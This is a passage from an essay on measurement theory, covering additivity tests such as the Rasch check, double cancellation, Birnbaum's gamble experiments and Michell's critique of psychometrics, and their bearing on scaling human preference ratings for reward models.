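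Student and Read tried Domingue's check on smaller samples. Even when they generated the data from the Rasch model, the average violation rate ranged from 3% to 20%, depending on the number of students and questions and on how much the questions varied in difficulty, so no fixed threshold can separate additive from non-additive data. They proposed fitting the Rasch model to the real data, simulating 100 datasets from it, and rejecting additivity if the real violation rate is higher than in 95 of them. They tested this on simulated 50-question exams in which success rose with ability much faster on some questions than on others, which breaks additivity. The procedure detected this in 97% of datasets with 1,000 students but in only 6% with 250 students, barely above its false alarm rate.

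They then examined 1,000 students' answers to 24 mathematics questions from the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test. The violation rate was 8.1%, compared with an average of 5.4% and a maximum of 6.9% in the simulated additive data. The usual measures of fit had shown no problem, which is a further reason not to infer common scales from a close fit.

One could adapt the check to responses by having judges compare the answer in each cell of a table with one fixed reference answer. The share of judges who prefer the cell's answer would replace the share of correct answers. The sample sizes don't carry over directly, but they suggest that passing such a test with a few hundred judgments would mean little.

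Double cancellation may not be the best condition to test. According to Heene and colleagues, R. Duncan Luce and Ragnar Steingrimsson argued in 2011 that some instances of it hold automatically once independence does, and recommended the Thomsen condition or conjoint commutativity instead. To test commutativity, researchers start with an answer that has some amount of padding and find how much padding would offset correcting the first error. Starting from that new amount, they find how much would offset correcting the second. Doing the two corrections in the opposite order should lead to the same final amount, and an ordinary statistical test can compare the two results. However, this method requires finding ties. Heene and colleagues note that double cancellation is often easier to test in decisions, because people only have to state preferences.

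### Tests on bets

Michael Birnbaum's experiments on bets test joint independence with people as judges. In *Violations of Branch Independence in Choices between Gambles* (Birnbaum and McIntosh, 1996), each bet had three equally likely prizes. Most people preferred a bet with prizes of \$2, \$40 and \$44 to one with prizes of \$2, \$10 and \$98. When a prize of \$136 replaced the \$2 in both bets, most preferred the bet with \$10 and \$98. If people valued a bet by adding the values of its prizes, the shared prize would make no difference to their choice. Birnbaum and McIntosh explain the reversal by weights that depend on a prize's rank within the bet, much as in a Choquet integral.

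Their design is useful for testing responses. As with two prompts, a reversal appears only if the trade-off lies between two ratios of weights, so they used six pairs with trade-offs from about 1.1 to 4.6. If the lowest, middle and highest prizes have weights in the ratio 3:2:1 and value is proportional to money, only a trade-off between 1.5 and 2 produces a reversal. The pair above, with a trade-off of 1.8, would produce one, but its neighbours, at 1.4 and 2.5, would not. They also mixed in many choices between bets with no prize in common, so that people would not get used to ignoring the shared prize.

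*Configural Weighting in Judgments of Two- and Four-Outcome Gambles* (Birnbaum and Veira, 1998) added a change of context, which makes it the closest precedent for a test across prompts. Sixty students judged 168 bets twice, once stating the most a buyer should pay and once the least a seller should accept. Most of the bets had four equally likely prizes. When the researchers replaced two low prizes common to both bets in a pair with two high ones, 29 students in the seller's role switched from favouring the bet whose other two prizes were similar to favouring the one whose other two were widely spread, and 8 switched the other way. In the buyer's role, the split was a less decisive 24 to 13. Independence also failed in both roles in other comparisons, and the failures differed between the roles.

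A model with one scale of value for both buyers and sellers, but different weights for each role, fitted the average prices closely. In bets with two prizes, the lower prize had 2.2 times the weight of the higher one for buyers and 1.2 times for sellers. Birnbaum and Veira warn that a correlation above .99 can hide systematic errors, so they also checked whether the model predicted how the order of bets would change when the shared prizes changed. The correlations between predicted and actual changes were .66 for buyers and .52 for sellers. This supports a common scale with changing weights, although they assumed that value was proportional to money in both roles and did not estimate a separate scale for each. The kettle procedure would have stopped at the last row of its table because neither role has an additive order, so it can miss a common scale that exists.

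### Whether noise supplies the intervals

One objection to all such tests is that human choices are too noisy for axioms about exact orders. Geoffrey Iverson and Luce wrote in 1997 (quoted by Heck and Davis-Stober) that statisticians tend to neglect structure, that measurement theorists neglect randomness, and that a complete treatment of both seemed well beyond current understanding. The later methods answer much of this objection by turning the axioms into constraints on probabilities, and the Swedish data show that real answers can violate these constraints by more than chance allows. Because choices are noisy, though, these tests need a lot of data.

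Michell (2008) argues in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* that psychologists accept the hypothesis that mental attributes are quantitative but do not seriously try to test this hypothesis. The same criticism could apply to developers who assign equally spaced numbers to ratings before training a reward model.

Michell also argues that models of test answers get their intervals from random error. Heene and colleagues explain the argument by comparing the Rasch model with an older model by Louis Guttman, in which a student answers a question correctly exactly when ability exceeds difficulty. Guttman's model gives only an ordinal scale, yet the Rasch model, which differs from it only by adding random error, gives an interval scale. The error must therefore create the intervals, and removing it would destroy the measurement, whereas in physics less error means better measurement. Klaas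 Sijtsma denied that this is a paradox. Heene and colleagues reply that he was discussing error in the data, while Michell's point concerns the error term in the theory.

The argument applies equally to the Bradley-Terry rule, whose log-odds also depend on raters' mistakes, but not to intervals derived from trade-offs. A noiseless judge would still find that four sentences of padding do as much harm as either the first error or the second, and the experimenter would find these ties more easily. Guttman's data don't show such trade-offs because they record only whether each student's ability exceeds each question's difficulty, not how one combination of ability and difficulty compares with another.

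People's choices provide both kinds of interval, so an experimenter can compare them. Suppose the padding test shows that the two errors are equally harmful. If log-odds measure the same thing, people should prefer the correct answer to the one-error answer about as often as they prefer the one-error answer to the two-error answer. If the rates are 80% and 60% instead, either people are noisier in the second comparison or the log-odds are a curved function of the additive value. Either way, the trade-offs could still have an additive order, but a reward model trained on the choices would treat the second error as less harmful than the first.
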